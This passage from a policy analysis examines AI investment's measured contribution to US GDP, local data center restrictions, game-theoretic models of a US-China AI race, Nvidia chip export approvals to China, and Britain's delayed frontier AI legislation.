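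Firms also have less influence over a government whose territory they can't easily leave. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that American businesses lost some of their power when social policy moved from the states to Washington during the New Deal, because leaving a state is much easier than leaving a country. A government that depends on investment can also offset strict regulation with financial favors, as Lindblom himself recognized. It might, for instance, require audits of AI developers and give the same companies a tax break.

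### How a server enters GDP

To judge how much the US government depends on AI investment, we need to know how much of it counts as American output. Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

In the formula GDP = C + I + G + X − M, C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other terms already include them. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, the server's price is counted in investment, even though the server was made abroad. Subtracting the same amount as an import removes the foreign production from GDP.

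Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the cost of installing a modern rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two-thirds of that. If a company imported the whole rack and American firms supplied everything else, those firms would receive about $1.5 million.

| Item | Effect on GDP |
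|---|---|
| Investment: the rack | +$3 million |
| Investment: building, power and cooling | +$1.5 million |
| Imports: the rack | −$3 million |
| Total | +$1.5 million |

Two-thirds of the spending does not count toward the total. The true figure would be even lower, because buying land produces nothing and some of the cooling and electrical equipment is imported.

But the rack can add more once it is running. Carpinelli and colleagues report rental prices of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. This income counts directly toward GDP if the computing goes to a final user, such as a consumer with a chatbot subscription or a foreign customer. If an American carmaker rents the rack to run its factory, the rental is an intermediate cost, and any benefit shows up in the value of the cars.

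Data center spending adds to economic growth only when it rises. A company that installs 1,000 racks every quarter adds to GDP each time, but adds nothing to growth after the first quarter. A politician who wants AI to keep lifting the growth rate therefore needs companies to build more each year than the year before.

### Estimates from 92 percent to almost nothing

The best-known estimate came from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. He calculated, without subtracting imports, that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. Gizmodo reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put the share at 39 percent for the third quarter. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026) covers a wider set of categories, including research and data centers.

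Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports when estimating AI investment's contribution to growth. This lowered the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from above one percentage point to about 0.3. They estimated that it averaged around 20 percent of growth over the first nine months. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" in 2025 because much of it added to output in Taiwan and South Korea.

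Federal Reserve Board staff published the most detailed method in July 2026. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers and parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, they found that AI-related spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1 percent growth, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports. In the previous quarter, the contribution was 0.75 points before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after.

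| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Patro and Rubinton | Third quarter of 2025 | Software, equipment, research and data centers | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment and software, less technology imports | About 20% |
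| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment, less imports | Basically zero |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Software, computers, data centers and power facilities, less net computer imports | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | The same | 0.73 of 2.1 points |

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth differ mostly because they count different things. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, compares several measures using the same data for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Technology investment, broadly defined, accounts for 50 percent of growth. Counting only computers and software lowers the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips lowers it to 36 percent. Knightley puts AI's share at about a third because some of this spending is unrelated to AI.

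Soto and colleagues' figure is probably a little high because they count too few computer imports. Some imported computers go to households, so they count only a fraction of computer imports, equal to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imported $100 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, they would count 62.5 percent of computer imports. But that share depends partly on imports of toys and clothes, which are much less likely than computers to end up in a business.

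Data revisions also affect estimates of AI's share of growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* cites the same Federal Reserve research for a contribution of 0.63 points to 1.6 percent growth, probably based on an earlier version of the data. In August, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) still put first-quarter growth at 2.1 percent. By late October the figure was 2.5 percent, according to *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The 0.73 points should be compared with the 2.1 percent figure, because later revisions may have changed AI's contribution as well.

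Percentages of growth are especially unreliable when growth is close to zero. Carpinelli and colleagues used data that showed the economy shrinking at a 0.6 percent rate in the first quarter of 2025, but the revised data in Brown's chart show growth of 0.1 percent. At that rate, a contribution of 0.3 percentage points would be 300 percent of growth.

None of these shares measures how much slower the economy would have grown without AI. Data centers compete with other projects for credit, electricians and electricity. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters to the start of 2026, and thinks technology spending displaced some of it. If builders had put up houses and factories instead, some of the growth would have happened anyway.

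### The third quarter of 2026

The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on November 25. The first estimate was 3.4 percent, and growth in the second quarter was 2.2 percent. In *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, Brown (2026) attributes the upward revision to the AI buildout, software investment and consumer spending.

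The AI buildout was large. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate in the October data. Home building shrank at a 3.3 percent rate.

But in the fastest quarter of growth for three years, imports cancelled out most of AI investment's direct contribution, leaving a very small net effect. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Some of those imports may have come early, because companies were stocking up on solar equipment for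 data centers before a 15 percent tariff took effect in December.

### Share prices and household spending

AI also affects growth through the stock market. When share prices rise, households that own shares feel richer and spend more. Calculations of how much AI investment adds to GDP don't include this extra spending.

Knightley estimates AI's effect on household spending from the rise in households' financial assets since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, from $109 trillion to $142 trillion. If households spend 1.5 cents of every extra dollar, the $33 trillion gain produces about $500 billion of spending over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year, which is 0.44 percent of GDP. The estimate is on the high side because it attributes the whole gain to AI, and share prices would surely have risen somewhat without it.

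Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites research by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of 2025's consumption growth to rising wealth. By the blog's calculation, GDP growth would fall by around two-thirds of a percentage point if household wealth merely stopped growing in real terms. That is close to the net contribution that Soto and colleagues found for AI investment in the first quarter of 2026.

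Share prices may also worry politicians more than construction does, because investors can mark down a company's shares within minutes of a president's announcement, while the company would take months to cancel a data center. The losses would fall mainly on the rich, since the top fifth of households by income hold 72 percent of the country's wealth, according to Knightley, but those households have lately driven consumer spending. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that an AI-led selloff had begun by late November. If it lasts, Block's theory predicts that officials will first try to restore confidence, and will feel freer to regulate only if that fails.

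### Measured growth and perceived growth

In November 2025 Trump wrote that AI investment was making the US economy the "hottest" in the world, but that "overregulation by the States is threatening to undermine this Growth Engine." He called for a single federal standard and signed his order against state AI laws the following month.

Trump's claim fit the last quarter of 2025 poorly. Soto and colleagues later estimated that AI added 0.14 points to growth that quarter, when the economy grew at a rate of only 0.2 percent. But Trump couldn't have known this in November, when Furman's 92 percent was the best-known figure. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs told the Washington Post that the growth story was so intuitive it may have limited the need to dig deeper.

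Lindblom's and Block's theories apply even if officials are wrong about how much AI contributes to growth. A president who believes that the economy depends on AI will protect the industry, whatever the national accounts show. Richmond Fed President Tom Barkin said in January 2026 that the economy had two engines, "the AI ecosystem and wealthy consumers," according to ColoradoBiz. Officials could get this belief from a central banker without being lobbied.

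Still, we would expect officials' beliefs to respond a little to evidence. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth in 2025 fell within months from nearly all of it to almost none, but the White House did not visibly soften its position. In March 2026 it was still asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Either officials did not accept the lower estimates or growth was not their main reason for favoring light regulation.

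Growth dependence is also harder to separate from lobbying because companies can influence how much officials think AI contributes to growth. Companies choose when to announce investments and how large to make them sound, and they often announce them alongside a politician. If officials overestimate AI's contribution because companies have encouraged them to, the companies are partly responsible for the resulting policy.

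Trade policy is better evidence of growth dependence than speeches are. AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, and Axios reports that the administration has largely shielded many of them from its broad tariffs. Trump gave up some revenue and made an exception to one of his favorite policies to keep data centers cheap. Growth dependence predicts such an exception, but fear of China or lobbying by chip buyers could also have produced it.

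### How much investment would a safety rule put at risk?

Trump's statement treated state AI rules in general as a threat to growth. Rules that directly limit data center construction should threaten growth far more than product regulations such as mandatory model testing, because they can prevent the investment itself.

The racks in Carpinelli and colleagues' example show how small the effect of a moderate safety rule might be. At the lower rental price, and after $200,000 a year in running costs, the owner recovers the cost of a rack in about eight and a half months. If a safety review delayed a model and left the rack idle for 30 days, recovering the cost would take about a month longer. But the rack would seldom sit idle, because demand for computing exceeded supply and someone else would rent it.

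For a rough estimate across the whole industry, suppose a fifth of the $700 billion goes to computing for new frontier models, and a safety rule makes companies cut that part by 10 percent. Both the fifth and the 10 percent are invented. Investment would fall by $14 billion, or 2 percent of the total. If companies import two-thirds of what they buy, American output would fall by about $4.7 billion, or roughly 0.015 percent of GDP, which a government would hardly notice in the growth figures.

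A power to halt models could reduce investment more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, and a developer that couldn't sell its best model for a year might not be able to pay them. Cloud companies and their lenders would then have reason to build less. Investors might also react to the possibility of a halt, even if none occurred, as in the example of the expected tax. The order that took Anthropic's two models off the market in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so the surge in computer investment that summer is weak evidence of what a longer halt would do.

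Developers can't easily escape rules on AI models by moving their data centers. California's frontier AI law applies to a developer whether its computers are in California or Texas. A governor who signs such a law therefore risks losing little local construction, which may help explain why Illinois could demand audits and still hope to attract data centers.

Growth dependence does not explain the executive order Trump signed in December 2025 well. The order told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave most state laws on data center infrastructure alone. That is an odd choice if he mainly wanted to protect investment, because the data center laws threatened it more. He may have respected the tradition that states control land use, or judged that voters who disliked data centers would punish him for overriding their local councils. Either reason would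 suggest that politics can outweigh growth, even when officials say growth is at stake.

### Places that stopped the building itself

Local governments have restricted data centers more firmly than Washington has restricted AI models, even though growth dependence should be strongest in towns and counties, because a company that dislikes one town's rules can build in the next. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped considering data center proposals for a year after residents objected to one planned near the city's drinking water wells. The same month, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project linked to Amazon.

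Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of US data center projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. The investment lost is smaller than these totals, because many delayed projects go ahead and a company turned away by one county can often build in another.

Residents object most often to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and the loss of land. Good evidence supports the complaint about bills. A utility that builds power stations and transmission lines for data centers may spread the cost across all its customers. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that data center growth could add $14 to $37 a month by 2040 to the bill of a typical household served by the state's largest utility. An independent monitor of PJM, which runs the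 grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of securing the region's power supplies for 2025–26 to data centers.

The evidence on water is more mixed. The Virginia commission found that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, although a few use much more. The effect depends on the cooling system and the local supply, so Tucson, which is in a desert, had more reason to worry than most cities. Complaints about land and noise are harder to express in dollars, but they matter to people who expected to live beside farmland.

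Data centers create few lasting local jobs. According to the same commission, a typical data center employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens. Politicians in Washington benefit from the national growth figures and rising share prices, while the county that hosts a data center gets the noise, the power lines and some tax revenue.

In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the industry supplied nearly a third of local government revenue. The county's supervisors still ended automatic zoning approval for new data centers in March 2025, though the growth-dependence explanation predicts that Loudoun should be among the last places to object. But the existing buildings can't leave, so the county risked only revenue from new ones. A county that hopes to attract its first data center may be more cautious about restricting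 them.

Statewide limits have been harder to pass. Legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed moratoria in early 2026. Maine's legislature approved one for large data centers in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after legislators declined to exempt a project at a former paper mill in Jay. The veto is the clearest case for growth dependence among these disputes, because a governor who was open to a pause rejected it to protect investment in a town that had lost a major employer.

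Texas is harder to explain with the theory. Its leaders have long competed for business with low taxes and light regulation, and they had welcomed data centers. But in August 2026 the state paused the grid approvals that data centers need before they can draw power. To avoid the pause, a company would have had to supply its own electricity or build elsewhere.

Texas officials had a strong reason to put the grid first. In February 2021 a winter storm caused blackouts across the state, and more than 200 people died. Factories, oil refineries and homes all depend on the same grid, so unlimited data center construction could endanger other sources of growth. The government's dependence on growth can explain the pause if we count the whole Texas economy, but then that dependence no longer implies that a government will give AI companies what they want.

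These limits aren't state restraint in the strict sense, and a town that turns away a data center hardly slows a developer that can train its next model somewhere else. A national moratorium, by contrast, would limit the computing power available for training. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. Candidates in the 2026 elections also campaigned against data centers, though mostly because of their effects on utility bills and neighborhoods.

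## Competition with China and the sale of AI chips

A national moratorium on data centers would slow every American AI developer without slowing China. Opponents of licensing, audits and powers to halt models raise the same objection. If officials hold back because of this objection, they should also be reluctant to sell China the chips it needs to catch up.

### When racing is the best reply

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair gives the American payoff first.

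| United States | China | Payoffs if racing is safe | Payoffs if any race risks a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Restrains | Races | 1, 4 | −1, 2 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

When racing is safe, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing, whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

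A government that expects to win may not want mutual restraint. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's name for AI. If Trump assigns a value of 3.5 rather than 2 to a race that America leads, he has no reason to sign a treaty that restrains both countries, even one that China can't break.

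Verification matters when both governments want restraint but don't trust each other. Suppose they agree to it, and each has a chance q of catching the other early enough to start racing too. A government that cheats gets 2 if it is caught in time and 4 if not, or 4 − 2q on average. It gets 3 by keeping the agreement, so cheating is better only if q is below one half. In this example, the agreement would still be worth keeping if inspectors missed four violations in ten.

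The last column adds a risk of disaster that subtracts 2 from each country's payoff whenever either one races. Racing against a restrained rival now yields 2, which is worse than mutual restraint. But if China races, the United States still prefers to race, because the danger exists either way and holding back would also leave it behind. Each government will therefore restrain its developers only if it expects the other to do the same. However, if a second racer makes disaster so much more likely that joining the race adds more than 1 to America's expected loss, the United States should hold back even if China races.

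### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can cut some safety measures and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 and has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

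A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals this loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

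With two teams and μ = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Knowing capabilities increases the danger compared with complete ignorance, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

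When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity (e), up to full safety. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one who is 0.6 ahead chooses 0.6. A government that fears China could therefore keep chips from it to widen its own lead, then use some of that lead to hold its developers to stricter safety rules.

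The model's assumptions that a single race decides the outcome and that nobody can impose rules on the teams both exaggerate the case against regulation. If developers release better AI systems every few months, a 30-day safety review is unlikely to make a country lose its lead permanently. Many of the teams are also American and subject to federal law. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other as well as with Chinese companies, and a federal safety rule that covered both would stop either from gaining on the other by skipping a test.

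### An argument for opposite policies

Officials and companies have used competition with China to argue both for and against restrictions. In his Paris speech of February 2025, Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. He also promised to protect American chips from misuse and block adversaries from obtaining dangerous AI capabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race", similarly called for less regulation at home and tighter enforcement of chip controls abroad.

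Companies had sent the White House their suggestions for the plan in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown how narrow America's lead was, and asked for relief from state AI laws. It also argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lacked the right to use copyrighted works. The China argument was convenient for OpenAI here, since copyright has very little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic cited the same competition in asking for stricter chip controls and government testing of models.

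Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a security argument for letting American developers move fast. He said in November 2026 that their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted chip restrictions for a similar reason, saying in a 2026 committee statement that keeping chips from China's military was "about winning the AI Arms Race".

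### What Washington allowed Nvidia to sell

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized chips, and Nvidia designs the most widely used ones. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022, and it also restricts exports of the equipment for making them. The equipment restrictions are why China finds the chips so hard to reproduce, as Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, explained in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026).

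Nvidia responded to the controls by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). China had once supplied at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue. Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* reports that the Commerce Department reversed the decision that August. In return, the government would receive 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia stopped making it within weeks.

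Nvidia kept asking to sell better chips to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials blocked a reduced version of Blackwell, its most advanced line at the time. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in early December to discuss the H200, and the administration approved sales the following week, this time seeking 25 percent of the revenue. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

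Trump announced the sales on December 8, 2025. Three days later he signed his executive order against state AI laws. The order said that America was in a race with adversaries and that its companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. He therefore cited the race as a reason to override state safety laws in the same week that he agreed to let China buy a much better chip.

Nvidia also won a fight in Congress that December, when lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defense bill. The act would have let American customers buy advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who sponsored it, said Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The White House supported Nvidia. The act's defeat is harder to reconcile with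 US-China rivalry than the H200 decision is, because the act would have helped American AI developers get chips before their Chinese competitors.

In January 2026, a new rule had the Commerce Department review applications to export the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presume that it would deny them. Exporters had to show that sales would not reduce the supply available to American customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains that they could send China no more than half as many chips as they shipped to US customers for domestic use.

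### Approved chips and delivered chips

On November 19, 2026, Mast published the government's licensing records. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD and other sellers had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 percent. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

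Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. The Chinese government was at least partly responsible. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that Chinese companies with American permission to buy the chips had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. These can't be the same chips that Nvidia reported selling, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. On November 17, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China but didn't explain why.

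The records are therefore better evidence of what Washington was willing to sell than of how much computing power China gained. Washington's willingness matters more for the rivalry explanation. Officials who approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba could not have counted on Beijing to block the imports.

### The case for keeping China dependent

The administration argues that the sales help the United States compete with China, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will earn less money to improve their own products if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's chips and software. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, saw the H200 as a compromise that would let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead in AI. Officials also stressed that the chips were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales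 to China gains steam* (2026).

Huang goes further, arguing that banning Nvidia from China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips before selling them to the rest of the world. He adds that China has many of the world's best AI researchers and that America should want them to use American technology.

Critics answer that China has too few good chips, so imports would mostly add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that sales could reduce America's advantage by filling China's gaps in advanced chips. It adds that Chinese policy already aims for self-reliance and restricts foreign companies as domestic ones improve. Chinese regulators considered making companies invest in domestic chips as a condition of importing H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export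 saga, as it happened*. Under such a rule, China could use American chips while it needed them and still build up Huawei.

Older chips can still be harmful. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best when Trump approved its sale to China, but it can train modern AI models. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had already reached China, and that some were at military AI research organizations.

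Events since then have favored the critics. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to develop its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind". If Chinese companies hardly order the chips, the sales aren't making them dependent. And if Huawei is many years behind, the United States had less reason to hurry. Huang can reasonably reply that the controls came first, and that Beijing might have pursued self-reliance less eagerly if it had never lost access. But that is an argument against the original controls. It doesn't show that selling H200s now would undo their effect.

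Some officials probably believed that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology, so the sales don't prove that their fear of China was insincere. But this fear did not decide the policy by itself. The same officials accepted the risk of selling chips to China when Nvidia wanted it, but refused to accept much smaller risks to America's lead, such as state disclosure laws. Lobbying explains this difference better than rivalry with China does.

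Trump also had his own reasons to approve the sales. He wanted calmer trade relations with Beijing, and the government would receive a quarter of the revenue. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, has pointed to a reported $25 million gift from Nvidia toward the White House ballroom, which he says came months before the H200 approval, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. The timing alone doesn't show that the gift influenced the approval.

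Nvidia's success doesn't fit the simplest lobbying story either, because AI companies disagreed, and Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Nvidia had a great deal at stake and a chief executive close to the president, and it achieved more than that story would predict for a divided industry.

### The restrictions of late 2026

Chinese developers have also been able to use advanced chips without importing any, by renting computing power from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires licenses for chips going to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Online stores and social media companies can still rent chips to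 recommend products and posts.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies there are exempt if they file reports. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it.

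Congress had wanted stricter controls for much longer. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's AI Overwatch Act 42 to 2, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). By July, legislators were trying to add three export measures to the 2027 defense bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the bill without them.

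Support grew in November after reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had helped supply China with restricted Nvidia chips. On December 1 Huang told legislators that Nvidia had never knowingly sold chips to customers who would divert them. But he accepted that some had ended up in China, according to Meeks. Two days later Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put all three measures into the final defense bill. Eastland describes what they would do:

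- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent overseas.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. Washington would first negotiate with allies, then impose the controls even on companies outside the United States.

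By December 4 Congress had not yet voted on the final bill. Trump is unlikely to veto it because he wants the money. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign it with "almost anything" in it (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The ban on Blackwell-class chips would change less than it seems, because Trump already says he opposes selling them to China. The H200 would apparently remain available under license. But a statute would stop him from offering better chips in his next trade negotiation, and the tracking and equipment rules would impose new obligations on powerful companies.

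These measures are the best evidence for the rivalry explanation. Congress had passed no binding safety law for frontier developers, but it was close to approving three sets of restrictions that chip companies had resisted, and leaders of both parties supported them. Fear of China seems to have helped legislators overcome the lobbying that defeated the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, though the Megaspeed reports also made Nvidia a much weaker opponent. The fear was not new in late 2026, so it can't by itself explain the timing.

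### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to discuss AI risks. In 2024 Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a wider dialogue on AI, and Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

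At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said the next round of talks would take place in November. Bessent expected the talks to cover methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of November 17, the talks had not taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

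Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own.

These agreements require little restraint. Neither country has to delay a model, and neither can inspect the other's laboratories, so the agreements don't make a government that cheats more likely to be caught. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

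But the talks show that rivals can cooperate on accidents that would hurt both of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between competitors, since lower enmity makes everyone in their model more careful. Accident warnings are a sensible place to start because they reveal less about a country's best models than an exchange of test results would.

An incident channel could strengthen regulation at home. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, only states have so far required such reporting. A president who wanted the channel to work would have a reason to support a federal requirement.

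After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He said America was leading in AI "by a lot". Frudd reports that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". His objection was to rules that would destroy the AI industry's value, which fits the growth dependence explanation better than fear of losing to China.

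## The United Kingdom and the European Union compared

The European Union has gone much further than Washington in regulating AI companies, but Britain, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit, has no binding rules written for frontier developers. If American politicians go easy on AI companies only because they fear China and super PACs, both Britain and the EU should be stricter. Neither has super PACs, and neither leads the race with China. London has Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company, and Paris has Mistral, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

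### Britain's missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Two weeks later the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, was more cautious: the government would "seek" legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would follow in 2025 to turn companies' voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, a government research body, into legal duties.

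Computer Weekly reports that a draft bill expected by the end of 2024 never appeared, and that there was still no consultation in spring 2026.

The government visibly changed direction in February 2025. At the Paris summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries supported. Ministers said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. A Labour MP instead told the BBC that Britain had little room to be anything but "downstream of the US". Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, not on bias or free speech. Later that month, the Guardian cited Labour sources who said ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration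 and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government replied that it was still committed to legislating.

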